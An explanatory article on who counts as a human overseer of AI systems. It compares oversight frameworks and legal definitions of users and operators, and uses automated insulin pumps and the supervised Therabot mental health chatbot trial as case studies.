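# Who counts as human oversight personnel: users, patients and operators of AI systems

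## What human oversight is and who might perform it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system in use and step in to reduce the risks it creates. Governments and AI companies rely on it as a safeguard, especially where an error could injure someone, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The overseer is usually easy to identify in a hospital or an air traffic control room, but it can be hard to tell whether a product that someone uses alone, such as a chatbot, has one.

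Consider a patient who uses a mental health chatbot. Late one night the patient types that they have been thinking about suicide, and the chatbot answers within seconds. The person overseeing the system at that moment might be:

- the patient, who reads every reply and can close the app
- a therapist, if the patient has one and the service shows that therapist the conversation
- a company reviewer, meaning an employee of the chatbot's provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) who reads conversations that software has flagged
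- a parent, if the patient is a minor and the parent can see the chat
- nobody.

The last possibility can happen without any malfunction. An automated monitor, software that scans conversations for signs of danger, may respond to the message by showing a hotline number without any person learning of it. Whether the chatbot then has human oversight depends on what the term means.

### Oversight as an assigned job

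*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Under its definition, one or more people, sometimes helped by software, monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for action. It considers oversight effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe.

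The word "deliberate" is the important one for deciding who the overseer is. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight "does not arise incidentally". Someone has to give named people the role, train them for it and fit them into an organisation. A relative who happens to glance at the patient's phone and takes it away may well prevent harm, but was not overseeing the chatbot in this sense.

The definition covers many kinds of intervention. An overseer may correct an output, halt a process, flag a case or escalate a decision, and over a longer period may have the system retrained or redesigned. The aims of oversight also vary in difficulty. The least demanding is for a human to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. It is harder to catch the system's errors and decide whether to override them. The hardest is to override bad outputs and leave good ones alone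 so reliably that human and machine together do better than either would separately. In the patient's case, a reviewer would have to distinguish clumsy but harmless replies from dangerous ones, and avoid making things worse by interrupting the harmless ones.

### Two layers and three levels

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight of AI using two layers. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people who do the task with it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer consists of monitoring that work, and has its own goals, supporting software, personnel and rules. The oversight layer always needs at least one person, but the task layer may have none, since some AI systems run without a human operator.

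In their radiology example, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in head CT scans. In the task layer, the software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan with this information and decides what to do for the patient. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, meaning a change in the software's performance over time.

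Overseers monitor the AI system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if needed, and then monitor again to see what has changed. A radiologist who spots a wrong output might judge it dangerous to the patient, override it and correct the report within minutes.

Other parts of the job run more slowly, which is why the framework has at least three levels of oversight:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The radiologist who corrects one patient's report is working at this level.
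- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look at alert rates, incident reports and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the software. They might do so every week or month, or after something has gone wrong, and they can suspend the tool or order its retraining.
- Compliance oversight deals with legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies audit the hospital's use of the tool, and they can restrict it or withdraw its certification.

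These levels matter for the patient using a chatbot at night. The chatbot company might employ people who study thousands of past conversations every month, and a regulator might audit that company, while nobody can enter tonight's conversation. Humans then oversee the chatbot but not this conversation. A patient therefore learns little from a company's statement that its product has "human oversight" unless the company also states the level.

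### Whether a user can be the overseer

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) distinguish users from overseers using the example of a patient who turns to a chatbot for mental health support. The patient is the user, and the overseers are other people who monitor the exchange to detect risky situations, such as the patient bringing up suicidal behaviour. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues likewise say in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report on the Dagstuhl seminar, that patients who use mental health chatbots are "not considered human oversight personnel". One working group at the seminar suggested that AI psychotherapy may need a control room from which staff could follow conversations and intervene. The group also thought parents might oversee AI that children use.

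Excluding patients from the role of overseer is understandable. Much of the danger lies in the interaction between patient and chatbot, so the overseer has to watch both sides of the conversation, which a patient taking part in it cannot easily do.

Gaube and colleagues, some of whom also worked on both of those texts, nonetheless treat the humans in their framework as roles rather than individuals, so one person may fill two of them. The radiologist, again the example, is a user when reading scans with the software's help and a real-time overseer when noticing that an output is wrong and overriding it. Their appendix on automated insulin delivery goes further and names the patient as the main real-time overseer of the pump.

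The two positions are compatible if assignment determines who counts as oversight personnel. A user can also oversee a system, provided someone has given them that role and the means to carry it out. The reporting radiologists in the example have the authority to override the software, the responsibility to watch each case, and relevant training. Nobody has given the patient using the chatbot a comparable role.

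*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated systems, and does not require that anyone be assigned the job. By this definition, ordinary users already do a great deal of oversight. Chatbot companies disclose that their products make mistakes and recommend that users check important information. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, stop to ask the user for approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this blurs the line between user and overseer and leaves the burden of oversight "almost entirely on users".

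Mitchell and colleagues see a problem in expecting an agent's user to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to have side effects. After enough requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the tools users would need for serious checking are "virtually absent", and that developers and deployers ought to share the work.

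*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats oversight even more broadly, as a human capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. This capacity depends on a person's motives and awareness, and on recognising when restraint is needed. On this view, formal roles in regulated institutions only partly express it.

The broad reading convincingly describes what users of chatbots and agents do, but it works less well for identifying the overseer. Small print telling a patient to double-check a chatbot's answers would be enough to make the patient the overseer of a system they had turned to in a crisis, and almost every system would count as having an overseer. The small print would not be enough under the narrower definition, because it neither trains the patient nor gives them a place in any organisation. The narrower definition also has a weakness, which Gaube and colleagues acknowledge. An organisation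 can create an illusion of control by appointing overseers who prevent nothing, so assigning an overseer is necessary but not sufficient.

Some users occupy a middle position, in which they report problems but have no duty to catch them. Ditz and colleagues include a direct channel from users to overseers in their model, and they describe user reports as an important oversight signal in many applications. In the seminar's discussion of driverless cars, passengers could do nothing about the vehicle except contact the remote overseer. Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described a more active role to the seminar, called "everyday oversight", in which users investigate, document and publicise the failures of algorithms. These users often find harms that formal audits miss, particularly harms to marginalised communities. Eslami also presented WeAudit, a platform for this work that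 users and industry practitioners helped to design.

Patients who use an AI system supply information that overseers would otherwise lack. But if a patient presses a "report" button after a bad reply, somebody else still has to read the report, judge it and act on it. Patients also have no duty to report bad replies.

### What an overseer needs

An assigned overseer may still be unable to help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk reliably. In its account, a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four hold.

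A person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change the outcome, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone whose controls make no difference, for example because a stop button is broken or the organisation ignores their decisions by default. A company reviewer who can read the patient's message but cannot pause the chat, write to the patient or alert anyone else would also lack causal power.

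The person also needs epistemic access, which means knowing that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. This knowledge need not be perfect. A physician who has seen few cases of a disease is less likely to notice that a diagnostic system has misdiagnosed it, and even an expert may not understand the situation if a warning leaves only a few seconds to react.

Control over one's own actions is a separate requirement. A person has it if they can choose any of the courses of action open to them and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, intoxication, a seizure or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which might be so uneventful that a normal person could not stay focused. Ditz and colleagues add threats from another person, since someone acting under a threat no longer controls their own actions.

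The last condition is suitable intentions. The person must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the interests of users and others. In an extreme case, a racist who oversees a university admissions system could deliberately override its high rankings of applicants of colour. A more ordinary problem arises when a manager uses AI to choose the best candidates for interview and must also correct any unfairness in the system's rankings. These duties conflict if the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Anyone who both uses and oversees a system may face some version of this conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws its advice for interface designers from co-design workshops and work design theory, and finds that this advice aligns with the four conditions. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting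 intentions, though more motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

How much power or knowledge is "enough" varies with the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the term vague. A factory robot might need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

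The patient at night does poorly on these tests. They can close the app, but that does not summon help. They are unlikely to know how this chatbot tends to fail in conversations about suicide. A crisis may reduce their control over what they do next, and they opened the app for support, not to supervise it. Yet the better-qualified people on the list are not necessarily in a better position to oversee the chatbot. A therapist who is asleep and has no access to the chat knows less about that night's danger than the patient does, however well trained they are. Different equipment and preparation could change how either of them does on the tests.

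### Responsibility, accountability and blame

According to Sterz and colleagues, the power, knowledge and self-control that an overseer needs to be effective also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist admissions overseer is fully responsible but ineffective, because that person's intentions don't fit the role. More than one party can be responsible at once. If a clinic had the same power, knowledge and freedom to act as the overseer it appointed, both would be responsible for the risk. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this account to law, where definitions of responsibility vary by field and country.

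Accountability, in the sense of "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct, is different from oversight. A person can have that obligation without having overseen anything. For example, a therapist might be named on a chatbot's website but never see a conversation. After a death, that therapist might face hard questions about exchanges they had no means of reading. A person can also oversee a system without being accountable for it. A contractor who reads flagged chats and can stop them is overseeing the system, even if nobody records the contractor's decisions or asks for reasons.

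Gaube and colleagues warn that designers and organisations can shift responsibility for a failure onto an individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. The person behind the wheel of a self-driving car faces the same risk. When they applied their framework to hiring and wrote down everyone's role, they saw a different risk, that neither of two formally designated overseers would be clearly responsible.

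Making overseers answerable can improve or worsen their work. Sterz and colleagues expect that someone who will have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand for fear of having no good explanation for changing it.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated oversight duty, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This gives some evidence of how overseers see their own part in a failure, but it does not settle whom an employer or a court should hold to account. The finding fits the idea that an overseer's title alone gives a person little sense of being able to affect what happens.

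### The words "user" and "operator"

Laws and company documents assign duties by role, but two of the most common role names have no stable meaning. "Operator" is the more ambiguous of the two, since it can refer to a person at the controls or to a company that has no contact with the patient.

In engineering, an operator is a person who runs a machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the word this way in 1983 when she wrote that the more an automated system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to intervene when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues apply her work to AI agents. Gaube and colleagues also use the word in this sense when they describe an operator who monitors single outputs. Such an operator may have oversight duties, but not necessarily.

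In the EU AI Act, "operator" is a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors (European Commission, *Article 3*). A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. None of the article's 68 definitions is for "user". A clinic that runs the chatbot as part of its service is a deployer and therefore an operator, while a patient who downloads it for private use is neither.

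That exception matters because the Act gives deployers the duty to assign overseers. As the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the Dagstuhl seminar, private end users have no duty under the Act to conduct oversight. She also asked what applies where there is no deployer, as with a smart toy. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), in discussing what the definitions exclude or leave ambiguous, notes that the limits of the exception also need care. For example, a self-employed person who uses one chatbot account for both client work and private troubles would be hard to classify.

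Under SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, the operator is usually a business. The law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines the operator as whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The protocol provision does not mention a human reading the exchange, so it seems an operator could send that referral automatically, with no overseer in the conversation.

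In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith use "operators" for those who build on Anthropic's platform and "users" for those who interact with the resulting products. They also distinguish users from overseers, writing that supporting human oversight means not undermining appropriate mechanisms for checking AI, rather than "doing whatever individual users say". In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the corresponding parties are OpenAI, developers and users.

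To see the differences, suppose a start-up builds the patient's chatbot on a larger company's AI model, and a clinic offers it to patients as part of their care.

| Vocabulary | Who is the "user"? | Who is the "operator"? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The patient | The person who runs the system, perhaps the patient or a technician |
| EU AI Act | The Act does not define the word | The start-up as provider and the clinic as deployer, among others |
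| California's SB 243, if the chatbot counts as a companion | The patient | Whoever makes the platform available, whether start-up or clinic |
| Anthropic | The patient | The start-up |
| OpenAI | The patient | The corresponding word is "developer", meaning the start-up |

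## Insulin pumps that the patient oversees

The clearest case of a patient overseeing an AI system is a person with type 1 diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump. In this disease the body stops producing insulin, the hormone cells need to take up glucose (sugar), so patients have to take it every day. Too little insulin raises blood glucose and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening, while too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures or unconsciousness when severe. With automated insulin delivery, software handles part of the dosing and the patient monitors the software.

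### How automated insulin delivery works

The German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) describes the system's three parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose continuously, an algorithm uses the readings to calculate how much insulin the body needs, and a pump delivers that amount through a thin tube under the skin. The next readings show the effect and the cycle repeats, which engineers call a closed loop. Current products are "hybrid" closed loops because the user must still calculate and give the dose for each meal.

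The Control-IQ software on Tandem's t:slim X2 pump is a good example of how much happens without the user. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025), in *What training and support do people need to make optimal use*, describe its rules. The algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and can change the basal rate, which is the slow background supply of insulin, every five minutes. It normally keeps glucose between 6.3 and 8.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L; multiplying by 18 gives the American unit, mg/dL):

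- If it predicts a level above 8.9, the pump raises the basal rate.
- If it predicts a level above 10.0, the pump also gives an extra dose, at most once an hour.
- If it predicts a level below 6.3, the pump lowers the basal rate, and at 3.9 it stops insulin altogether.

Users can also choose a sleep mode, which has a narrower target of 6.3 to 6.7 and gives no automatic extra doses, or an exercise mode with a higher target.

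The algorithm cannot detect that the user is about to eat, so the user estimates the carbohydrate in the meal, enters it, and starts a bolus, a larger dose given at once. Young people with newly diagnosed diabetes, or those caring for them, started a median of 4.7 boluses a day in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2026). Users can also give themselves a bolus to lower high glucose, so both the software and the user make corrections.

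### The patient's role in the oversight framework

Gaube and colleagues name the patient as the pump's main real-time overseer. In Appendix D of their framework, they add that a parent, another caregiver or a school nurse occasionally fills this role. They also include the patient in the task layer, as the person who counts carbohydrates and starts meal doses.

The pump or phone displays the patient's current glucose, an arrow showing its direction, and the amount of insulin still active from earlier doses. Alarms sound, vibrate or change colour. The patient can also compare the display with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating.

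With this information the patient can:

- accept the system's recommendation
- override it with a manual bolus
- set a temporary glucose target
- check the sensor with a finger-prick blood test
- switch the automation off.

The appendix gives the patient direct authority to do all of this and makes them responsible for checking that the sensor data are valid and for responding to alerts. The pump logs the interactions automatically, so the patient doesn't have to write a report after each override.

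Clinicians, the manufacturer's safety engineers and data scientists oversee the pump at the systemic level. They look for patterns, such as high glucose after most meals, in routine reviews about every three months and after safety incidents. Clinicians can change the underlying therapy settings, and manufacturers can update the pump's software. They may also need to see the algorithm's intermediate calculations, which the patient does not need for real-time oversight.

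### One night with a false low

Gaube and colleagues list "compression lows" among the system's failure modes. When a sleeper lies on the sensor, glucose falls in the fluid around its tip, so the sensor reads low even though blood glucose has not changed. The following example is invented but uses Control-IQ's sleep-mode rules. The patient's true glucose is about 6.6 mmol/L when they roll onto the sensor during the night.

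| Time | Sensor reading (mmol/L) | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | 5.1, falling | The pump lowers the basal rate | The algorithm |
| 02:15 | 3.9 | The pump stops insulin | The algorithm |
| 02:25 | 3.0 | An urgent alarm wakes the patient, who feels no symptoms and does a finger-prick test | The patient |
| 02:28 | 3.0 | The test reads 6.6. The patient eats nothing and rolls off the sensor | The patient |
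| 02:45 | 6.5 | The pump restarts insulin | The algorithm |
| Next clinic visit | – | A report shows repeated stops at night | The clinician, who may change the settings |

The patient could not have turned this alarm off in advance. On the Dexcom and Medtronic sensors that *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2020) describes, users can turn off every alert except the urgent one at 55 mg/dL (about 3.1 mmol/L).

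A rough calculation shows how much difference the finger-prick makes. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (2025), which covers a rival system, reports that the median user took 41 units of insulin a day, about 57% of it basal insulin (roughly one unit an hour). The median settings were based on one unit lowering glucose by 2.8 mmol/L and covering 9.3 grams of carbohydrate. On those figures, half an hour without basal insulin would leave the patient's glucose about 1.4 mmol/L higher than otherwise, at around 8.0, which is harmless. If the patient had believed the sensor and eaten 15 grams of sugar, their glucose would have risen by another 4.5 to about 12.5, well above the usual upper limit of 10.0.

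A patient who assumes every night alarm is false will eventually sleep through a real glucose low. Sensors differ, and *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2024) gives figures for one. A laboratory analyser confirmed 55% of that sensor's alarms at 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), but only 5 of 42 at 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). The sensor also missed real lows, raising an alarm within 15 minutes for 66% of blood readings below 70 mg/dL and 7 of 17 below 54 mg/dL. The patient therefore needs to check alarms with a blood test and notice symptoms when no alarm sounds.

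### How well the arrangement works

The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 patients to a closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and sensor without the automation. Over six months, average time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points amounts to more than two and a half hours a day. Time below range also fell slightly. Neither group had a serious hypoglycaemic event, but one patient using the closed loop had ketoacidosis.

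Both groups wore sensors and pumps, so the trial is good evidence for the automation. It is weaker evidence about the patient's oversight, because patients in both groups could intervene and no group used the device unwatched. The trial supports the combination of patient and machine. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pooled seven randomised trials and found a similar gain of about 12 points, by day and by night.

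The benefit persists in ordinary use. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (2021), more than 9,000 people kept a gain of over 10 percentage points in time in range for a year, although the data came from the manufacturer's database and covered only people with enough sensor readings. In the more recent Omnipod 5 data, the median gain was 16 points, and the proportion of users who met the common target of more than 70% of the time in range rose from 13% to 35%.

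Results for dangerous events are more mixed. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (2025), followed 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 at 250 diabetes centres. Those using closed loops spent 64% of the time in the target glucose range, against 52% for those using a pump and sensor without automation, and had fewer hypoglycaemic comas. The difference in severe hypoglycaemia was not statistically significant. Ketoacidosis was more common with closed loops, at 1.74 cases per 100 patient-years against 0.96, and the gap was widest among those whose long-term glucose control was poor (5.25 against 1.53).

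The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. One possible explanation is that users trusted the automation too much. Gaube and colleagues warn that an overseer may not notice a blocked pump, and the algorithm can then keep signalling for insulin that never reaches the body. Karges and colleagues call for more user education, and the German Center for Diabetes Research passes on their advice to check for ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis, when a patient may be deteriorating.

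Alarms are another weak point, because frequent alarms can make people less attentive to them. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, define alarm fatigue as responding poorly to warnings, or turning them off, after frequent false or unnecessary ones. Lying on the sensor often causes false alarms by producing false low readings. In one anonymous survey that they review, about 25% of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly. Estimates of the prevalence of alarm fatigue range from zero to 60%, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

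### When the software fails the user

In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which displays pump data and gives users limited control of the pump. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone would relaunch it each time. According to the US Food and Drug Administration notice *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the resulting Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

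The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States. By 15 April 2024 there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, although the recall required a correction and users kept their pumps.

Tandem wrote to customers on 26 March and asked them to update the app, watch the battery, charge the pump before bed and carry backup supplies. Some users still had battery problems after installing the first update, and Tandem released another fix in August. Until then, the patient's oversight duties included guarding against a software fault.

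A patient could respond to a low-battery alert by charging the pump, but was unlikely to work out that a phone app was draining the battery. Finding the cause took someone who could compare reports from many users. Appendix D describes only real-time and systemic oversight of insulin delivery, but this recall also involved compliance oversight, since a regulator classified the fault and published the warning.

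A 2025 recall involved an error that was even harder to see. Some Tandem pumps misjudged the glucose trend if the sensor connection dropped while readings were above 255 mg/dL, and could then give too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA record. The user might notice the gap in the readings, but not the faulty calculation that followed. In 2026 certain Omnipod 5 pods had a problem that did not affect the accuracy of the glucose readings. The manufacturer had still reported 476 serious injuries by 17 April, according to the FDA, so accurate readings do not guarantee that someone will notice a problem in time to prevent harm.

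### Why a patient can do this job

Patients usually come to the pump with training and experience. The participants whom Lawton and colleagues interviewed had lived with diabetes for an average of almost 30 years. Before they started using Control-IQ, they had to complete online modules, pass a quiz and attend a one-hour group session. Research staff then reviewed their data at four scheduled visits over a year, and participants could contact them in between. This arrangement comes close to the explicit assignment that Gaube and colleagues require, because a clinic prescribes the system, prepares the patient and stays involved.

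Even so, the 22 interviewees wanted continuing help. One, who struggled to analyse the data, valued "a second pair of eyes". Some needed support to unlearn old habits and take a more passive role. Overseeing this device well includes leaving it alone when it is working, which can be hard for someone who has made every dosing decision for decades.

The patient also knows what result to aim for, because glucose has a numerical target, and later readings show the effect of an intervention. If the patient doubts the sensor, a finger-prick blood test provides an independent measurement, and physical symptoms provide another check. A person who takes advice from a chatbot rarely has anything equivalent to the finger-prick test, and lay users often fail to catch a chatbot's errors.

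Finally, the patient can act on what they find by switching off the automation and returning to manual dosing, and they have a strong personal interest in getting the decision right. An alert, trained patient with working equipment can therefore meet all four conditions of effective oversight. However, the appendix lists both safety and keeping the mental burden of the disease low as the patient's intentions, and these can conflict, for example at three in the morning.

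It is harder to tell how critically patients use their authority. In the study of newly diagnosed young people, the median rate of overriding the bolus calculator was between 2% and 4%, depending on age group. That rate alone doesn't show whether the calculator was right almost every time or users accepted its suggestions without much thought.

### When the patient cannot oversee the pump

Sleep is the most regular interruption to the patient's oversight. The pump keeps adjusting insulin all night, but the patient can't supervise it unless an alarm wakes them. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, a 2018 review, notes that alarms may disturb a partner more than the wearer, who often sleeps through them. The partner then becomes the overseer in practice, perhaps without any training, and a patient who sleeps alone has no such backup.

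Severe hypoglycaemia is a deeper problem because it can disable the person who is supposed to correct it. A confused or unconscious patient can't interpret the display, do a blood test or treat the low. Symptoms may not give enough warning. Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, estimate that 20–40% of people with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. Automated delivery makes lows less frequent and less severe, but these patients remain at higher risk. The pump can stop delivering insulin without the patient's help, but it can't remove insulin already in the body, so another person may have to treat the patient.

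A caregiver has to oversee a young child's pump from the start. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* (2025) summarises a trial in children aged 2 to 6, in which time in range rose from about 57% to 69% with Control-IQ and barely changed with standard care. The rate of severe hypoglycaemia was the same in both groups, with two cases among the 68 children using the closed loop and one among the 34 receiving standard care. One child in the closed-loop group had ketoacidosis. Children can therefore benefit from a device they can't oversee, provided an adult oversees it for them.

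That adult's job can be exhausting. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes a 10-year-old boy whose caregivers had to intervene on 12 of 14 nights, for one to two hours at a time. When he lay on his sensor, it gave false low readings, so the system cut his insulin and his glucose later rebounded. The caregivers gave 18 manual corrections in two weeks and often watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes afterward, because the extra insulin could cause a real low once automatic delivery resumed. They also became less responsive to the repeated alerts. Overall, his glucose was more stable than before.

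This is a single, selected case, and the average family fares better. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (2026) reviewed 18 studies. In the observational studies, automated delivery reduced caregivers' distress by about half a standard deviation. It also modestly reduced patients' distress. But the user still has to enter meals, answer alarms and maintain the equipment.

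Old age alone does not prevent a patient from overseeing an insulin pump. In *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* (2026), 97 users aged 60 to 90 spent an average of 76% of the time in the target glucose range and only 1.1% below it. They had used insulin pumps for an average of 12 years, though, so the result may not apply to beginners or to people with dementia. Guidelines recommend screening older adults for cognitive impairment.

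More people are likely to take on this role. In its 2026 standards, the American Diabetes Association removed some treatment requirements for starting automated insulin delivery. Bruttomesso and colleagues recommend that every caregiver learn to use each device, follow clear protocols and know whom to call when something goes wrong. They consider this especially important when several people share a patient's care or caregivers change.

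## The Therabot trial, where staff supervised every reply

In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, clinicians and researchers oversaw the software by reading its replies and contacting patients when something went wrong. The patients had no duty to oversee it, unlike people who wear insulin pumps.

### The chatbot and the trial

Therabot is a smartphone app that uses generative AI to write each reply instead of choosing from a script. It has been in development since 2019. Experts wrote example conversations between therapists and patients based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. The developers used these to fine-tune existing language models, and added a separate model that screens messages for signs of a crisis. They hope to reach people who can't get a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the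 clinical psychologist who led the project, estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to the registration reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating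 Disorders*.

The journal *NEJM AI* published the results in March 2025. A Medscape report, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), gives the average change in symptom scores, where a larger fall means more improvement:

| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
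| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorders | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

All the differences between the groups were statistically significant. News coverage usually reported reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating disorder symptoms, but those percentages describe the Therabot users alone. People on the waiting list also became less depressed, so only about 3.5 points of the 6.13-point drop in Therabot users' depression scores at four weeks can be credited to having the app.

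The comparison group received no treatment, which limits the conclusion further. The psychiatrist John Torous pointed out in The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) that the design can't show whether talking to ChatGPT, or even playing Tetris, would have helped as much. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, wondered whether being told to wait had made the comparison group feel worse.

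### How staff supervised the conversations

An automated alert could bring a conversation to the staff's attention, or they could notice it through their own reading, according to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The alert came from the crisis model when it detected high-risk language. The app then displayed a flashing button that connected the user to the emergency number 911, the 988 suicide lifeline or a crisis text service. At the same time, a member of the care team called or texted the user to assess the danger and, if necessary, arrange more intensive care. The model sometimes flagged people who were talking about death but had no intention of acting on it, which the staff member could find out by asking.

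Therabot continued the conversation even if the user ignored the button and refused the call. Jacobson feared that shutting it down could do serious harm. He preferred that people "continue to have something they're already willing to engage with".

Trained clinicians and researchers also reviewed the chatbot's replies for mistakes. If a reply was inappropriate, the team contacted the participant to correct it. Participants could report errors themselves.

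During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because Therabot had written something inappropriate, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people with access to the app, although some people may have needed more than one.

Staff rarely intervened relative to the number of messages. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,100. This figure includes only the errors that staff recognised.

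### Supervision after the patient had seen the reply

Staff reviewed Therabot's replies only after participants had received them, and Hepburn's account mentions no deadline for doing so. This supervision could limit the harm from a bad reply, but it couldn't stop a participant from reading it.

How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the participant might act. Suppose the chatbot wrongly advises someone to stop taking an antidepressant. If a clinician calls the next morning, the person may have missed only one dose. But if the chatbot encourages a suicidal person at two in the morning, a call later that morning may come too late. The trial relied on the crisis model to alert someone immediately in such emergencies. A participant who described the danger in words the model did not recognise would have had to wait until a person read the conversation.

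Other studies have accepted longer delays. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff checked conversations for alarming replies two or three times a week, so a harmful suggestion could have gone uncorrected for days. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that helps people stop smoking, but it would offer little protection in a suicidal crisis. A promise that staff will review every conversation is therefore of little use unless it includes a time limit.

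Apart from the delay, the Therabot staff came close to meeting the four conditions of effective oversight. They had clinical or research training and could read both sides of the exchange, which gave them the knowledge they needed. They also had power over the outcome because they could correct the chatbot's advice and bring in further care, although they couldn't make a participant answer the phone.

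### What the trial can show about Therabot without the staff

No group in the trial used Therabot unsupervised, so the results, like those of the insulin pump trial by Brown and colleagues, come from a person and a machine working together. Appelbaum said the trial had not handed patients over to a chatbot, but saw a temptation to conclude that "we can just turn patients over to chatbots".

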